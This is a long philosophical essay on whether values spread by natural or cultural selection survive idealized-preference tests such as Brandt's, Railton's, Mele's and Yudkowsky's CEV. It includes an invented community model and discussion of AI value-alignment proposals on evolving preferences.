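In *Know Thyself*, Leder doubts that patients in cognitive therapy find the beliefs that underlie their moods. In an example from a training handbook, a patient who is miserable at home one weekend thinks that she should have a date on Saturday night. The therapist keeps asking what this means to her, until she says that she is a loser whom nobody loves and that she will always be alone. The therapist would treat this as the belief underlying her mood. But a Freudian might as easily have led her to repressed anger about losing her parents' affection, and that might have seemed equally true to her.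 Leder thinks that patients often invent such explanations to make sense of how they feel, and that they feel better because they have a more helpful way to think about their lives.

Leder's argument draws partly on experiments in which small cues, such as a messy room, seem to change people's behaviour without their noticing. Many such experiments have replicated badly. But Leder also cites two reviews, one of 32 meta-analyses and one of 17, which found no significant differences between therapies based on different theories. Beck replied that the other therapies also work by changing how patients think. That may be true, but it doesn't show that any of the therapies correctly identifies what caused the problem.

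This makes a survival test hard to run in practice. Suppose a therapist traces Owen's craving for prizes to his parents' neglect, and the craving fades over the following year. He may have learned its true cause, or he may have acquired a plausible story that made prizes seem less urgent. Only learning the true cause would count under Brandt's test, which requires vivid awareness of facts, but Owen would feel the same either way.

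### From mild likings to ambitions

Owen's craving differs from these feelings in ways that suggest it would be harder to shift. Participants in conditioning experiments acquire a mild liking in a single session and have no reason to defend it. Depressed patients usually want to lose their symptoms, while Owen may be proud of his ambition and have built a career around it. *Evaluative Conditioning* also lists the importance of pairing in everyday life as an open question, so it isn't clear that people acquire ambitions in the way they learn to like faces.

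Participants in these experiments also received very little information. Students heard one sentence about a room, and transplant patients answered one question about the pandemic. Brandt and Railton both had far fuller information in mind, and a desire that survives one sentence might not survive fuller information. Since nobody can give a chemist full information, no experiment can settle whether Owen's craving would survive it.

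The causes that people learned about were also recent events in their own lives, such as rain that morning. A student who blames the room can expect to feel better outside, but Owen will still be descended from successful status-seekers wherever he goes, so he can't treat his ambition as a passing effect of his surroundings. He might find the ancestral story more disturbing for that reason, or decide that it simply describes what he is like.

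## What each test does with values spread by selection

Owen inherited a sweet tooth as well as a craving for status, and he stiffens when someone with a foreign accent joins his table at lunch. His sister Clara cares far more about her own son than about other people's children. Suppose that a taste for sugar, partiality to one's children, the drive for status and hostility to outsiders all became common because they helped people's ancestors reproduce.

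In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that human beings are xenophobic, aggressive and easy to indoctrinate, and that selection favoured all three traits. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober explains in *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory* that, for selection to have favoured xenophobia, people in some ancestral population must have differed in how xenophobic they were, the more xenophobic must have been fitter, and children must have tended to inherit the trait. It is easy to believe all this of a liking for sweetness. It is more doubtful for hostility to outsiders, because each generation could learn it from the last rather than inherit it. To begin with, though, we can assume that people inherit all four values through their genes.

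The table applies five tests under that assumption. The survival test is Brandt's, and the next two are Railton's and Yudkowsky's. Under Mele's bypassing test, a value is objectionable if it bypassed the person's capacities for control over their mental life. The benefit test is the demanding standard that a process must tend to produce desires whose satisfaction is good for the people who have them. None of these philosophers gives a verdict on exactly these four values. Two of the table's verdicts rest on what an author states about a similar case, and the others are inferences.

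| Test | Taste for sugar | Partiality to one's children | Drive for status | Hostility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival test | Keeps it: there is no learned association to undo | Keeps it, though concern for other children may grow | Keeps the inherited core; learned additions may fade | Keeps the inherited core; hostility that depends on false beliefs may fade |
| Informed self (A+) | Keeps it, in moderation, for the sake of health | Keeps it unless the parent's other aims oppose it | Depends on what it costs and whether the person minds it | Usually removes it because of its costs, but can keep it (stated for cruel desires) |
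| CEV | Keeps it: few people wish to lose it entirely | Keeps it: few parents wish to lose it | Depends on whether people wish to lose it; rival wishes cancel | Removes it if people wish they hated less (stated for Fred's hatred) |
| Bypassing test | Keeps it: there were no capacities to override | May remove it if it arrives suddenly in an adult | Keeps it, unless it first appears in adolescence | Keeps it, for the same reason as sugar |
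| Benefit test | Keeps it: it fed hungry ancestors | Removes it: selection would favour it at parents' expense | Probably removes it: selection would favour it in miserable men | May keep it: it may have served the hostile |

### Nothing to unlearn

Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy works mainly by undoing associations. If Owen liked sweetness the first time he tasted it, he has no association to undo, unlike the woman who craved condensed milk.

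Owen could still try counterconditioning by thinking of the dentist's drill whenever he thinks of cake, but this seems more likely to put him off cake than off sweetness. Much of what we call a taste for sugar is learned. For example, Owen may want one brand of cola because he drank it on childhood holidays. Going over the facts might end his desire for the cola but leave him just as fond of ripe peaches.

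Clara's partiality is harder to classify because it is a difference between how much she cares about her son and how much she cares about the boy next door. If she went over vivid facts about that boy, such as his nightmares and his bad chest, she might come to care more about him while loving her son as much as before. Brandt's test would then have weakened her partiality without weakening her love. Learning why parents evolved to love their children probably wouldn't weaken either. Brandt would presumably defend affection for one's son as he defended affection for one's mother.

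Hostility to outsiders usually comes with beliefs, for instance that they steal or look down on us. Correcting these beliefs should remove the hostility that depends on them. But Owen might be left with an unease that no fact about foreigners could remove. By Brandt's definition this unease would be rational, and keeping foreigners away from the lunch table would contribute to Owen's good. Sennett made the same complaint about the compulsive eater, whose craving also survives the facts, but Owen's unease harms other people as well as himself.

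### What the informed self would oppose

Railton distinguishes what is *a* good for someone from what is *the* good for them. Something is a good for A if A+ would want it for him other things being equal, and the good for A if A+ would want it for him on balance. Sweetness is a good for Owen because Owen-Plus, imagining himself with Owen's sense of taste, would want him to enjoy it. But on balance, Owen-Plus would want him to skip the second slice. As with Lonnie's milk, the advice depends on how the slice would affect him, not on where his appetite came from.

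Clara-Plus would know why parents favour their own children, and would want Clara to stop favouring her son only if favouring him conflicted with something else she cared about. Suppose Clara teaches at her son's school and wants to treat all her pupils alike. Clara-Plus might want her to be less partial when she marks his essays, but the reason would be Clara's desire for fairness, not the origin of her partiality.

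Owen-Plus would also know what the foreigners at lunch were like. If one of them would have become Owen's closest friend, Owen-Plus has good reason to want Owen to lose his hostility. This argument depends on Owen wanting friends more than he wants to be left alone with his own kind. It would fail for a man who flourished in a feud. Railton accepts that even cruel desires might be part of someone's good, so a hostile desire that passes his test may still be one nobody should act on.

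These judgements could vary from person to person, but Railton expects people with similar constitutions and circumstances to have similar interests. He expects the most agreement about what is desirable where people are most alike, as in their basic motives. Selection is one thing that makes people alike, so the informed selves of most parents will probably agree about loving their children. They may agree less about status, because the case against it depends on how much each person wants sleep, friends or a quiet conscience.

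### What people wish they didn't want

CEV may remove an inherited desire if people wish they didn't have it. Many people wish they liked sugar less, but few would choose never to enjoy it again. They object to the strength of the desire. An AI could therefore weaken the desire in its model of them, as Yudkowsky imagines an AI reducing Fred's hatred, without removing the desire entirely.

Few parents wish they loved their own children no more than other people's. Clara might admire a saint who cared equally about every child without wanting to become one. If the AI modelled her without her partiality, the modelled Clara might be ashamed of having bought her son a piano when other children needed shoes, but the real Clara, unlike Fred, never hoped to change.

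Hostility to outsiders is the most likely of the four to disappear, because many hostile people also believe that hatred is a bad reason for harming anyone. Someone like Frank, who thinks hatred is an excellent reason, would keep his hostility in his own extrapolated volition. The AI would act on it only if it cohered with other people's wishes.

That requirement affects the four values differently. Two parents who want the same school place for their children have conflicting wishes, as do two chemists who want the same prize. But parents could agree more generally that everyone should be free to put their own children first within reasonable limits, and chemists might agree that there should be prizes to compete for. An AI could act on these shared wishes without taking anyone's side.

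Hostile groups would find it harder to get agreement on a similar freedom, because the people they want to harm would strongly oppose it. Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier to counter a coherent wish than to create one, so these opponents would have a good chance of blocking the freedom, even if the haters endorsed it wholeheartedly.

### Does selection bypass people or build them?

Owen has a sweet tooth because of selection that happened before he existed. If a value bypasses his capacities whenever he acquires it without assessing it, the sweet tooth fails Mele's test, since he probably can't get rid of it either. If bypassing means overriding capacities that someone already has, the sweet tooth passes, as a baby's desire for warmth does.

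It makes more sense to require that something was overridden, because selection also helped build the capacities Mele wants to protect. Owen assesses his ambition by remembering past prize ceremonies and imagining future ones, and his memory and imagination have evolutionary histories too. A test that rejected everything selection had given him would leave him nothing to control his desires with. But this doesn't vindicate every inherited value. A teacher can teach a boy both to reason and to despise foreigners, and teaching him to reason doesn't excuse the prejudice. Selection may similarly have given Owen both his powers of reflection and his unease at lunch.

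A test based only on whether a person's capacities were overridden gives an awkward result when a desire develops late. Clara was thirty-two when her son was born, and able to assess a new value. Suppose that within a week she cared about him more than anything else, having deliberated no more than if someone had secretly drugged her. Mele's test would then seem to count more strongly against her love than against Owen's sweet tooth, which he had before he could assess anything. The same might be true of an ambition that appeared at fourteen.

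Mele's exception for people who arranged the bypassing themselves would cover Clara if she had chosen to have a child, knowing how parents come to feel, but not a woman whose pregnancy was an accident. That woman could reply that she has since thought about her love and is glad to have it. Her reply seems good enough, but it appeals to her endorsement, which a pure history test isn't supposed to rely on.

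The benefit test gives still odder results, since it counts more heavily against Clara's love for her son than against Owen's dislike of foreigners. A sweet tooth probably helped the people who had one when food was scarce, and hostility may have helped hostile people at their neighbours' expense. Selection favours parental love because it helps the children, and would favour it even if it left parents poorer and more anxious.

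Many parents find bringing up children deeply fulfilling, but largely because they love the children, so defending parental love by citing this fulfilment would rely on the very desire being tested. We could instead require a process to serve everyone it affects, which would count against hostility and in favour of parental love. This comes close to Railton's standard for moral intuitions. It may be a good standard for morality, but it no longer tells us what is good for the person who has the desire.

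### One aversion, two routes

All four values so far have come through the genes. Suppose Anton and Bela grew up in different valleys and feel equally uneasy around strangers. The unease spread in both valleys because travellers carried a disease, and families who avoided them lost fewer children. In Anton's valley, the wary families passed on genes for wariness. In Bela's, neighbours noticed that these families were doing better and copied them, and parents have taught their children to avoid strangers ever since. The disease died out long ago, and neither man has ever had a bad experience with a stranger.

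Bela's aversion is a clear example of Brandt's second kind of mistake, an attitude that someone absorbs from a culture without experience of the thing. If it would fade as he went over the facts, it is irrational. Anton's aversion fits none of the four kinds, and he has no childhood lesson to unlearn. Selection favoured both aversions for the same reason, and they feel the same, but Brandt's test may discount Bela's while still counting Anton's.

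The history tests can also separate the two men. If Bela's parents punished him for asking what was wrong with strangers, Petersen's version of Sumner's requirement would rule out his aversion as the product of indoctrination, but not Anton's, because nobody indoctrinated him. The endorsement tests give the same result for both men unless only one of them minds where his aversion came from.

Brandt's test is meant to tell us which desires contribute to a person's good. That makes it hard to defend treating Anton's and Bela's aversions differently on the grounds that Bela can lose his and Anton can't, though a therapist might sensibly decide that there is no use in criticising Anton's. How someone acquired an aversion is also an unreliable guide to whether it will fade. If Bela's parents drilled him relentlessly from infancy, his aversion may never fade, while Anton's might be weak enough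 to disappear once he pictured a few strangers clearly.

Another defence is that Bela's aversion isn't based on experience of strangers. But neither is Anton's, unless we count his ancestors' experience, and then we should also count the experience behind Bela's customs. Railton points out that selection favours whatever meets an organism's needs in a particular environment, whether or not it represents that environment accurately. Avoiding strangers could have saved lives during the epidemic even if everyone was completely wrong about them. Neither the genes nor the customs give the men a good reason to avoid strangers now.

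Anton has had his aversion in some form from the beginning, which perhaps makes it more truly his own than Bela's. But he may also have been short-sighted from the beginning, and that doesn't make short sight good for him. A desire differs from short sight because it is part of what a person cares about, but this doesn't distinguish Anton from Bela, who also cares about avoiding strangers. The defence seems to need the further claim that Anton, unlike Bela, could not have been the same person without his aversion.

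### Sober and Neander on what selection explains

Philosophers of biology have argued over a similar claim since the 1980s. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober argued that natural selection can explain why a population consists of individuals with a certain trait, but not why any one of them has it. For example, it may explain why today's giraffes are long-necked animals rather than other animals with shorter necks, without explaining why a particular giraffe has a long neck instead of a short one. Karen Neander replied in 1988 that selection can also explain why an individual has a trait. If Sober is right, the fact that ambition won Owen's ancestors mates helps explain why ambitious people are common, but not why Owen is ambitious.

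Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, begins with a tempting argument against Sober that proves too much. The argument is that selection for ambition helped Owen's ancestors to have children, which helps to explain why Owen exists, and that whatever explains why he exists helps to explain why he is ambitious. By the same reasoning, if our ancestors once benefited from having an appendix, their appendixes would help to explain why we have opposable thumbs. In Sober's own comparison, his sweet tooth explains why the waiter brings him a dessert, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream.

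Sober then imagines a small family tree in which each organism has one parent. An organism with trait G has two offspring, which inherit G. Another organism has trait B and leaves no offspring because selection works against B. If selection had favoured B, the organism with G would have had either no offspring or the same ones, still with G. In the same way, if selection had favoured unambitious men, other people would have been born instead of Owen, rather than Owen being born unambitious. As Birch explains, the argument needs the further assumption that an individual could not have had different parents.

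Neander replied that selection is cumulative. When a trait depends on many genes, selection can make an early step common, so later mutations are more likely to occur in individuals who already have it. Selection then helps to produce the combination of genes as well as to remove the alternatives. Denis Walsh answered on Sober's behalf that Sober's argument applies equally to traits that depend on many genes.

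Birch rejects a different premise, Sober's assumption that selection explains why an individual has G rather than B only if that same individual would have had B under different selection. Birch imagines being stuck in London because there are leaves on the line and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would alone have got him to Paris, so by Sober's criterion neither explains why he is stuck. He then describes a moth that is dark because its parents had genes for dark colouring. If selection was so strong that pale parents would have died before breeding, they could not have produced a pale version of this moth. Sober's criterion would then make the parents' genes irrelevant to their offspring's colour, which is absurd.

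Birch replaces Sober's criterion with one from Michael Strevens. We imagine the most plausible way the alternative could have come about and see which actual events we had to change. Birch argues that these events can include selection, so selection can help to explain an individual's traits after all.

Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, thinks that Sober's opponents still need to explain what makes someone the same individual. In his example, Helgeson took the subway and reached work at 9:00. If he had walked, he would have arrived at 9:30, and the person arriving would clearly have been him, because he would have been the same man who left home. If he had died in the night and his colleague Charlotte had arrived at 9:30, nobody would say that he had arrived late. An evolutionary history that took a different course long before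 Owen's birth contains nobody who is continuous with Owen in this way. Anyone who says that it would have produced an unambitious Owen has to explain why that man would be Owen rather than someone else.

Helgeson also offers Sober's opponents a possible reply. They may only want to explain why Owen is ambitious, without comparing him with an unambitious version of himself. Selection could help explain his ambition even if Sober is right about the comparison.

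### The cause of my desire

The dispute matters most for history tests, which evaluate the process that formed a particular person's desire. If Sober is right, Owen became ambitious rather than unambitious through inheritance from his parents and his own development, so the test would apply to his conception and upbringing. Ordinary inheritance involves no manipulation, and the reproductive success of ambitious men long ago would be irrelevant. If Neander or Birch is right, selection is part of the history of Owen's own desire and can count against the desire under the benefit test.

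An endorsement test is less sensitive to whether selection explains why a person has a value or only why the value is common. Suppose Owen objects to being ambitious because ambition won his ancestors wives. On Sober's view he has misdescribed his own case, and learning this might relieve him. But he could object instead to belonging to a species in which ambition spread that way, and he would probably feel much the same. Brandt's procedure would also have to use the corrected explanation, and whether Owen's ambition survived it would still depend on how he reacted.

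Even by Sober's criterion, the selection of customs explains why Bela is wary rather than friendly. If his neighbours had copied friendlier families, he might have been born to the same parents and learned to welcome strangers. But Anton is in the same position as Owen. If selection had favoured friendliness in Anton's valley, other people would have been born there instead of a friendly Anton.

But this difference doesn't always match the one between genes and culture. A creed may spread because its followers have large families, and then selection affects who is born. Someone whose grandparents would never have met without the creed is like Anton in this respect, although he learned his faith, as Bela learned his wariness.

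This shows a real difference between the two men, but not one that justifies different conclusions about what is good for them. Bela's aversion is accidental in a way that Anton's isn't, because Bela could have grown up without it if selection had gone differently. Yet a friend from across the river might enrich either man's life, and avoiding strangers no longer protects either of them from disease.

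### Which values go

Hostility to outsiders is the easiest of the four values to remove. Brandt's test removes it if it would fade as the person went over the facts, which is most plausible when the hostility is learned or depends on false beliefs. Railton's test removes it if it frustrates other things the person wants more, and Yudkowsky's removes it if the person wishes not to have it. The same tests can remove the drive for status from some people and leave it in others. A moderate taste for sugar is likely to survive.

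History tests are the main threat to partiality toward one's children. They remove it only if love that arises without deliberation counts as bypassing the parent, or if we reject desires that selection would have spread whether or not they were good for the people who had them. The second standard would disqualify Owen's ambition because of how it spread, but it would also disqualify Clara's love for her son.

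## Whose reflection decides when selection has shaped the judge

Clara-Plus, Clara's informed self, approves of Clara's partiality to her son, and the informed selves of most parents would approve of theirs. But Clara-Plus judges that partiality by Clara's other values, which selection also helped to shape. If some people in the distant past thought it wrong to favour their own children, they may have raised fewer children, and such doubts would then have become rarer.

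Few people will regret the loss of those critics, but it is more worrying if a value spreads and displaces others that were worth keeping. The people who hold it may then approve of it, with full information and after careful thought, only because the values that would have led them to object have dwindled. An endorsement test gives their approval the same weight as any other.

### A value that outgrows its critics

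An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each member of a community holds one of three values. Expansion is the desire for one's own group to grow and settle new land. Fairness is the desire for everyone, including outsiders, to have a fair share. Curiosity is the desire to understand the world. A value's weight is the share of members who hold it, which is 0.2 for expansion, 0.5 for fairness and 0.3 for curiosity. Everyone has full information and reasons without error.

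The expanders want expansion to count and fairness not to, because fair shares would leave them too little land. The fair-minded want the reverse. The curious want curiosity to count and don't object to the other two. A value stays if its supporters have at least as much weight as its opponents. At the start, expansion fails, with a weight of 0.2 for it and 0.5 against. Fairness stays, and so does curiosity, which nobody opposes.

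Suppose the community puts off applying the test. The expanders have large families, and children take after their parents. Expansion's weight grows by half in each generation, while the other two weights stay the same. Dividing all three by their total then turns them back into shares.

| Generations passed | Expansion | Fairness | Curiosity | Shares after rescaling | The test removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
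| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20%, 50%, 30% | Expansion |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 27%, 45%, 27% | Expansion |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 36%, 40%, 24% | Expansion |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 46%, 34%, 20% | Fairness |

Rescaling divides both sides of each comparison by the same number, so it never changes the result. Expansion still fails after two generations, by 0.45 to 0.5, but after three it passes, by 0.675 to 0.5, and fairness fails. Nobody has changed their mind, and everyone has had full information throughout. There are as many fair-minded people as before, and their arguments are no worse. Slower growth would only postpone the change. If expansion grew by a tenth in each generation, it would pass after ten generations instead of three.

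Both results are reflectively stable. The community's remaining values don't conflict whether it removes expansion at the start or fairness three generations later, and in either case it would say that it had applied the test at the right time. Yudkowsky allowed for self-consistent end points like these two, and the growth of one group determines which of them the community reaches.

The later expanders know that their value is winning because of their large families, and they are proud of this, unlike Owen, who may be embarrassed by his ancestors' success. Suppose the curious, however, come to oppose any value that wins by numbers alone. Expansion then needs a weight of 0.8, so it fails after three generations but passes after four, with a weight of just over 1.0. The objection delays the result by only one generation because it is a value like any other, and loses influence as the people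 who hold it become a smaller share of the community.

The other tests don't help much. A survival test removes nothing, because the facts never weaken anyone's desire. Mele's bypassing test removes nothing either, because no one's capacities were overridden. The benefit test does count against the desire to expand, which would have spread whether or not it was good for the expanders, but it counts against parental love for the same reason.

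The example is simplified. Real people hold many values, and fairness may help a group compete, for instance by making its members better trading partners. But the result requires only two opposing values, one of which spreads faster, and a test based on the balance of approval.

### Too much competition or too little

Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes something similar on a much larger scale. Competition among advanced beings might keep producing intelligence and complex organisation while gradually eliminating everything people now care about. Bostrom argues that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits succeed. People would have to adopt it before competition had displaced their values, so an earlier generation would decide which later values were acceptable. Such a policy might also require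 more control over people's lives than many would tolerate.

Robin Hanson, the economist who criticised CEV, has nearly the opposite worry. In his writing on cultural drift, he argues that the world now has a few large cultures, with too little competition between them to weed out norms that threaten their survival. His main example is low birth rates. If he is right, present values are partly the product of drift, and protecting them from competition could preserve values that arose by accident. Bostrom's argument favours judging early, but Hanson's gives a reason to doubt that the present is a good time to judge from. Still, a norm that helps a culture survive may make its members worse off.

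### Letting the past decide

The simplest remedy is to apply the test before selection has changed the weights and to keep to the result. The community would then remove expansion at the start.

CEV does this in part. Yudkowsky would base the first extrapolation on the people alive when the AI carries it out, and let them decide whether to give anyone else a say, such as chimpanzees. The expanders couldn't gain influence by having children afterwards, because those children would have no say unless the first generation gave them one. But if an AI carried out the same procedure three generations later, it would consult a community in which the expanders' values had already prevailed. The people alive now are also a later generation, living after other people's values have died out.

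Giving past generations a veto can do terrible harm. If Americans of 1800 had held one, they might have prevented some of the greatest moral improvements in their country's history. Yudkowsky imagines them seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended. Others would be horrified that federal law had imposed on every state what they saw as a few white people's opinion about whether black people were people. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that.

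An idealized-preference theorist can reply that these are actual people's reactions, and that many of them depended on false beliefs about race. Fully informed Americans of 1800 might have welcomed much of what they saw. That makes the earlier standpoint more attractive, but only where the objections come from ignorance or error, and the three-value example has no errors to correct.

The American case also shows that a value can win partly because its side has more people and still be the better one. The Union's larger population helped it win the Civil War. Population growth also makes expansion succeed in the example, but the Union's advantage in numbers is no reason to think better of slavery.

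Yudkowsky expects that something about the future will horrify people today however well things go, because values will keep improving. This would make it very hard for his proposed Last Judge to decide whether to stop the AI. In one example, a future majority decides that babies should develop in whatever way their own minds lead them, even if they never become recognisably human. The judge sees parents weeping, reads philosophers' wise justifications, and must decide whether this is a moral advance or a catastrophe. The judge might be horrified in either case, so can't decide on the basis of horror alone.

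Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, estimate another drawback of giving weight to people's past values. They simulate a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. People's values move towards those of their neighbours, towards whatever suits their social environment, and towards their assistant's picture of them. That picture is always somewhat out of date because it is a running average of the values they have held.

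In the simplest version, one person lives in an environment that changes at a steady speed *v*. The person's values end up trailing behind it by a distance of

(α + λ) / (λ × *w*) × *v*

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture, and *w* is how fast the person learns from the environment. With the simulation's default settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the distance is 40 × *v*. With no pull from the assistant it would be 20 × *v*, so the assistant doubles the lag. Faster updating reduces the lag but can't remove it.

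In another simulation, the environment changes suddenly and drastically. People whose assistants have a weak pull soon adapt, but those whose assistants have a strong pull stay badly adapted and keep using them because person and assistant still agree.

However, this model measures how well people are doing by how closely their values fit their environment. In a world that rewarded expansion, a fair-minded woman would count as badly adapted, and an assistant that helped her stay fair-minded would count as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making ethical prescriptions, and that resisting social change can be morally necessary. Their results show that people who hold on to earlier values will fit a changing world less well, but whether that matters depends on what the world is changing into.

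### Letting the future decide

The case for the later standpoint is that people's values often improve. Yudkowsky thinks later generations will see some practice that seems normal today the way we see slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He wants an AI to look far enough ahead to discover this now, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

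In the example, though, after three generations most people with a view about fairness oppose it. An AI that looked that far ahead would find their objections and remove fairness from the start, although most of the first generation who had a view supported it.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build the later standpoint into a formal requirement. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so their designers need to govern that influence rather than treat preferences as fixed targets. One of their conditions, "reflective endorsement", concerns how dissatisfied a person would be with everything that happens to them up to some time *T*, judged by the preferences they have at *T*. Their dissatisfaction is high if they would much rather some readily available part of that history had gone differently. An AI system may act only in ways that keep this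 dissatisfaction below a set limit.

Suppose all three values belong to one woman, with weights that measure how strongly she holds them. Her AI assistant keeps showing her the pleasures of expansion, which strengthens that value by half each year. If *T* falls after two years, she looks back and objects to what the assistant has done, but if it falls after three, she is content on balance and the assistant passes. A slower assistant would fail at three years because her sense of fairness would still outweigh her desire for expansion. By this condition alone, an assistant can therefore do better by changing her more thoroughly.

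Kanwal and Tran recognise that the result depends on the date, and mention alternatives such as requiring endorsement over a period. They also propose other conditions, but two of these give the woman little protection. One limits the conflict between different layers of a person's preferences, such as immediate wants and lasting values. Her inner conflict would fall once expansion had clearly won, so she might meet this condition better if that happened quickly than if she stayed evenly divided for years. The other forbids an AI system to make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and hers are accurate throughout. A third condition, which limits how far the system may change people's preferences, is more relevant, and raises the question of how to judge a process of change.

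The woman's contentment is therefore no better evidence that the assistant was good for her than the obedient wife's approval was of her schooling.

### Requiring both to agree

We might count a value only if both the earlier and the later community would keep it. This protects people from the biases of either community, but it can leave few values. The first community would reject expansion, and the community three generations later would reject fairness, so only curiosity would count. The rule would discard the values of 70 per cent of the first community and about 80 per cent of the later one.

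Kanwal and Tran describe a similar rule that Carroll and colleagues proposed for AI in 2024. Under this rule, an AI system may follow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always meets this standard, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often lead to inaction. Doing nothing also isn't neutral in the three-value example, because expansion keeps growing if nobody acts.

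In the same work, Carroll and colleagues show that AI designers already favour one standpoint or another, whether or not they mean to. Methods that learn from people's demonstrations favour the preferences people had early on. Training on people's ratings favours how they feel after using the system. Recommender systems typically favour what engages people at the moment.

A compromise would avoid the deadlock. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and future selves. We can apply this idea to the community by averaging each value's share over several generations, but the result depends on how many generations we include. From the start to the fourth generation, fairness narrowly wins by 0.39 to 0.37. If we include the fifth, expansion wins by 0.42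 to 0.36. Giving less weight to later generations could keep fairness ahead for longer, but the expanders would ask why their descendants should count for less.

### A veto for distant selves

Yudkowsky's early rule about distance let remote future selves warn people but hardly ever direct them. The more specific a warning was, the less agreement it needed and the more distant the selves who could give it, whereas a specific instruction needed more agreement.

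This would limit the harm that the later expanders could do. They might stop the first generation from giving away a valley that its descendants would want, but they couldn't order anyone to conquer the next one. If the later expanders' values are bad, the first generation loses only that option.

But a series of warnings can have the same effect as an order. The expanders might object to giving away the valley, then to sharing grain with outsiders, then to limiting the size of families. If the first generation obeyed every warning, it might have no choice but to expand. To prevent this, someone would have to judge the warnings together. The rule also doesn't prevent growth that needs no instruction from the future. The expanders win by having children, and a veto over particular acts doesn't stop that unless someone uses it to forbid large families.

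Yudkowsky later worried that such rules could make it too hard to adopt better ones. That worry applies here too, because a veto for the later expanders could block the first generation from adopting a better rule about vetoes.

### Judging how values change

We could also ask which kinds of change should count, rather than when to judge. An AI working out a community's values might include changes caused by learning and argument but leave out those caused by some groups having more children than others. In the example, everyone already knows the facts and nobody changes their mind, so the weights stay as they were at the start and expansion fails. This extends the CEV proposal to leave out some of the ways ideas spread.

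The AI's task is harder when several kinds of change happen together. Suppose a reformer persuades her neighbours and also has nine children who agree with her. The AI has to estimate how many people in her grandchildren's generation would have agreed with her if she had had only two children. It also has to decide whether teaching one's own children counts as argument.

The most relevant condition in Kanwal and Tran's proposal limits how far people's preferences under an AI may differ from how they would develop under some baseline, both in total and at any one time. If the baseline is life without the AI, and expansion would have spread just as fast without it, there is no difference and the condition is met. If the baseline is the weights at the start, the condition amounts to judging from the earlier standpoint. A limit on the speed of change might not help either. Expansion's share of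 the community rises by about 7, 9 and 10 percentage points in the three generations, so a rule that allowed a shift of 10 points per generation would let it take over.

Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting. For a pupil with an AI tutor, it might be what the pupil would have come to value with a human tutor. They also warn that a baseline without intervention is inadequate if people's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, for example because of addiction or discrimination. An AI may then need to change that direction, but deciding when to do so requires a standard for better and worse preferences.

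Even small changes of mind in real people are hard to classify. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many dependent children they had, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Each session included 60 comparisons, and six came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answers to the repeated questions between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average. They changed them more often when the choice was difficult.

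Suppose someone would have given a kidney to one patient last week but would give it to another today. Keswani and colleagues argue that whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither depends on why the person changed. About half of the participants in their study came to rely on fewer of the patients' features as it went on. An AI should follow their later choices if they were working out what mattered to them, but it should probably discount those choices if they were getting tired, as they might have been. Since it's impossible to tell which happened from the choices alone, the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

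Asking for reasons wouldn't uncover what happens in the three-value example. The expanders can explain their value clearly, and none has ever changed their mind; there are just more of them. To exclude that growth, a filter would need a standard for whole populations, perhaps that a value shouldn't gain influence merely because the people who hold it have more children.

It would be unjust for a government to give less weight to people's wishes because their parents had large families, though this standard has some appeal when we imagine the expanders overwhelming everyone else. Each expander in the third generation has as much at stake as anyone else, and could fairly object to having less say because of their grandparents' choices. The filter protects fairness as a value by treating some people in a way many fair-minded people would reject.

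The objection is weaker when an AI is estimating the values of people who don't yet exist, because leaving out the expanders' possible grandchildren doesn't deprive any living person of a say. This is a reason to ignore future population growth in CEV, but not to discount people already alive because of past growth.

### Choosing among idealized selves

Each of these remedies requires someone to decide which idealized people have authority. Full information doesn't settle the question, because in the example both communities know all the facts and still disagree about what to want. Two fully informed versions of Owen might also disagree if they had learned the same facts in different orders.

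Letting Owen's present values choose between kinds of reflection is a problem because those values conflict, and the conflict is part of what he hoped reflection would resolve. He might also be mistaken about which kind to trust, and if his present opinion settles the matter, he can never discover the mistake. Asking what method he would choose after proper reflection would be circular, as Yudkowsky warned, and every further check on the method could itself be checked.

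The methods may well agree about many things. Whatever Owen reads, and in whatever order, he is unlikely to decide to spend his life eating bricks. When all or nearly all of his possible informed selves reject something, he has good reason to reject it too. But the expanders and the fair-minded disagree about ends, and there is no reason to think that more information or more careful reasoning would make them agree.

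When Owen's possible selves disagree, he can treat them as advisers and decide how far to trust each one. He might trust one who wants him to spend more time with his friends, because he can already see the appeal, and be wary of one who wants him to give up chemistry for reasons he can't follow. But he would then be partly choosing what to value as well as discovering it, and his present ambition would influence the choice. Yudkowsky makes a similar concession about the programmers of CEV when he writes that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

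Yudkowsky also suggests a way to make such a decision less self-serving. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are afraid of making a terrible mistake. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist who was building one and would ignore any instruction to follow the Qur'an. They would want him not to trust his present opinions, and to take account of what everyone in the world would want if they knew more. Yudkowsky then tries to follow the advice he would give to the al-Qaeda programmers.

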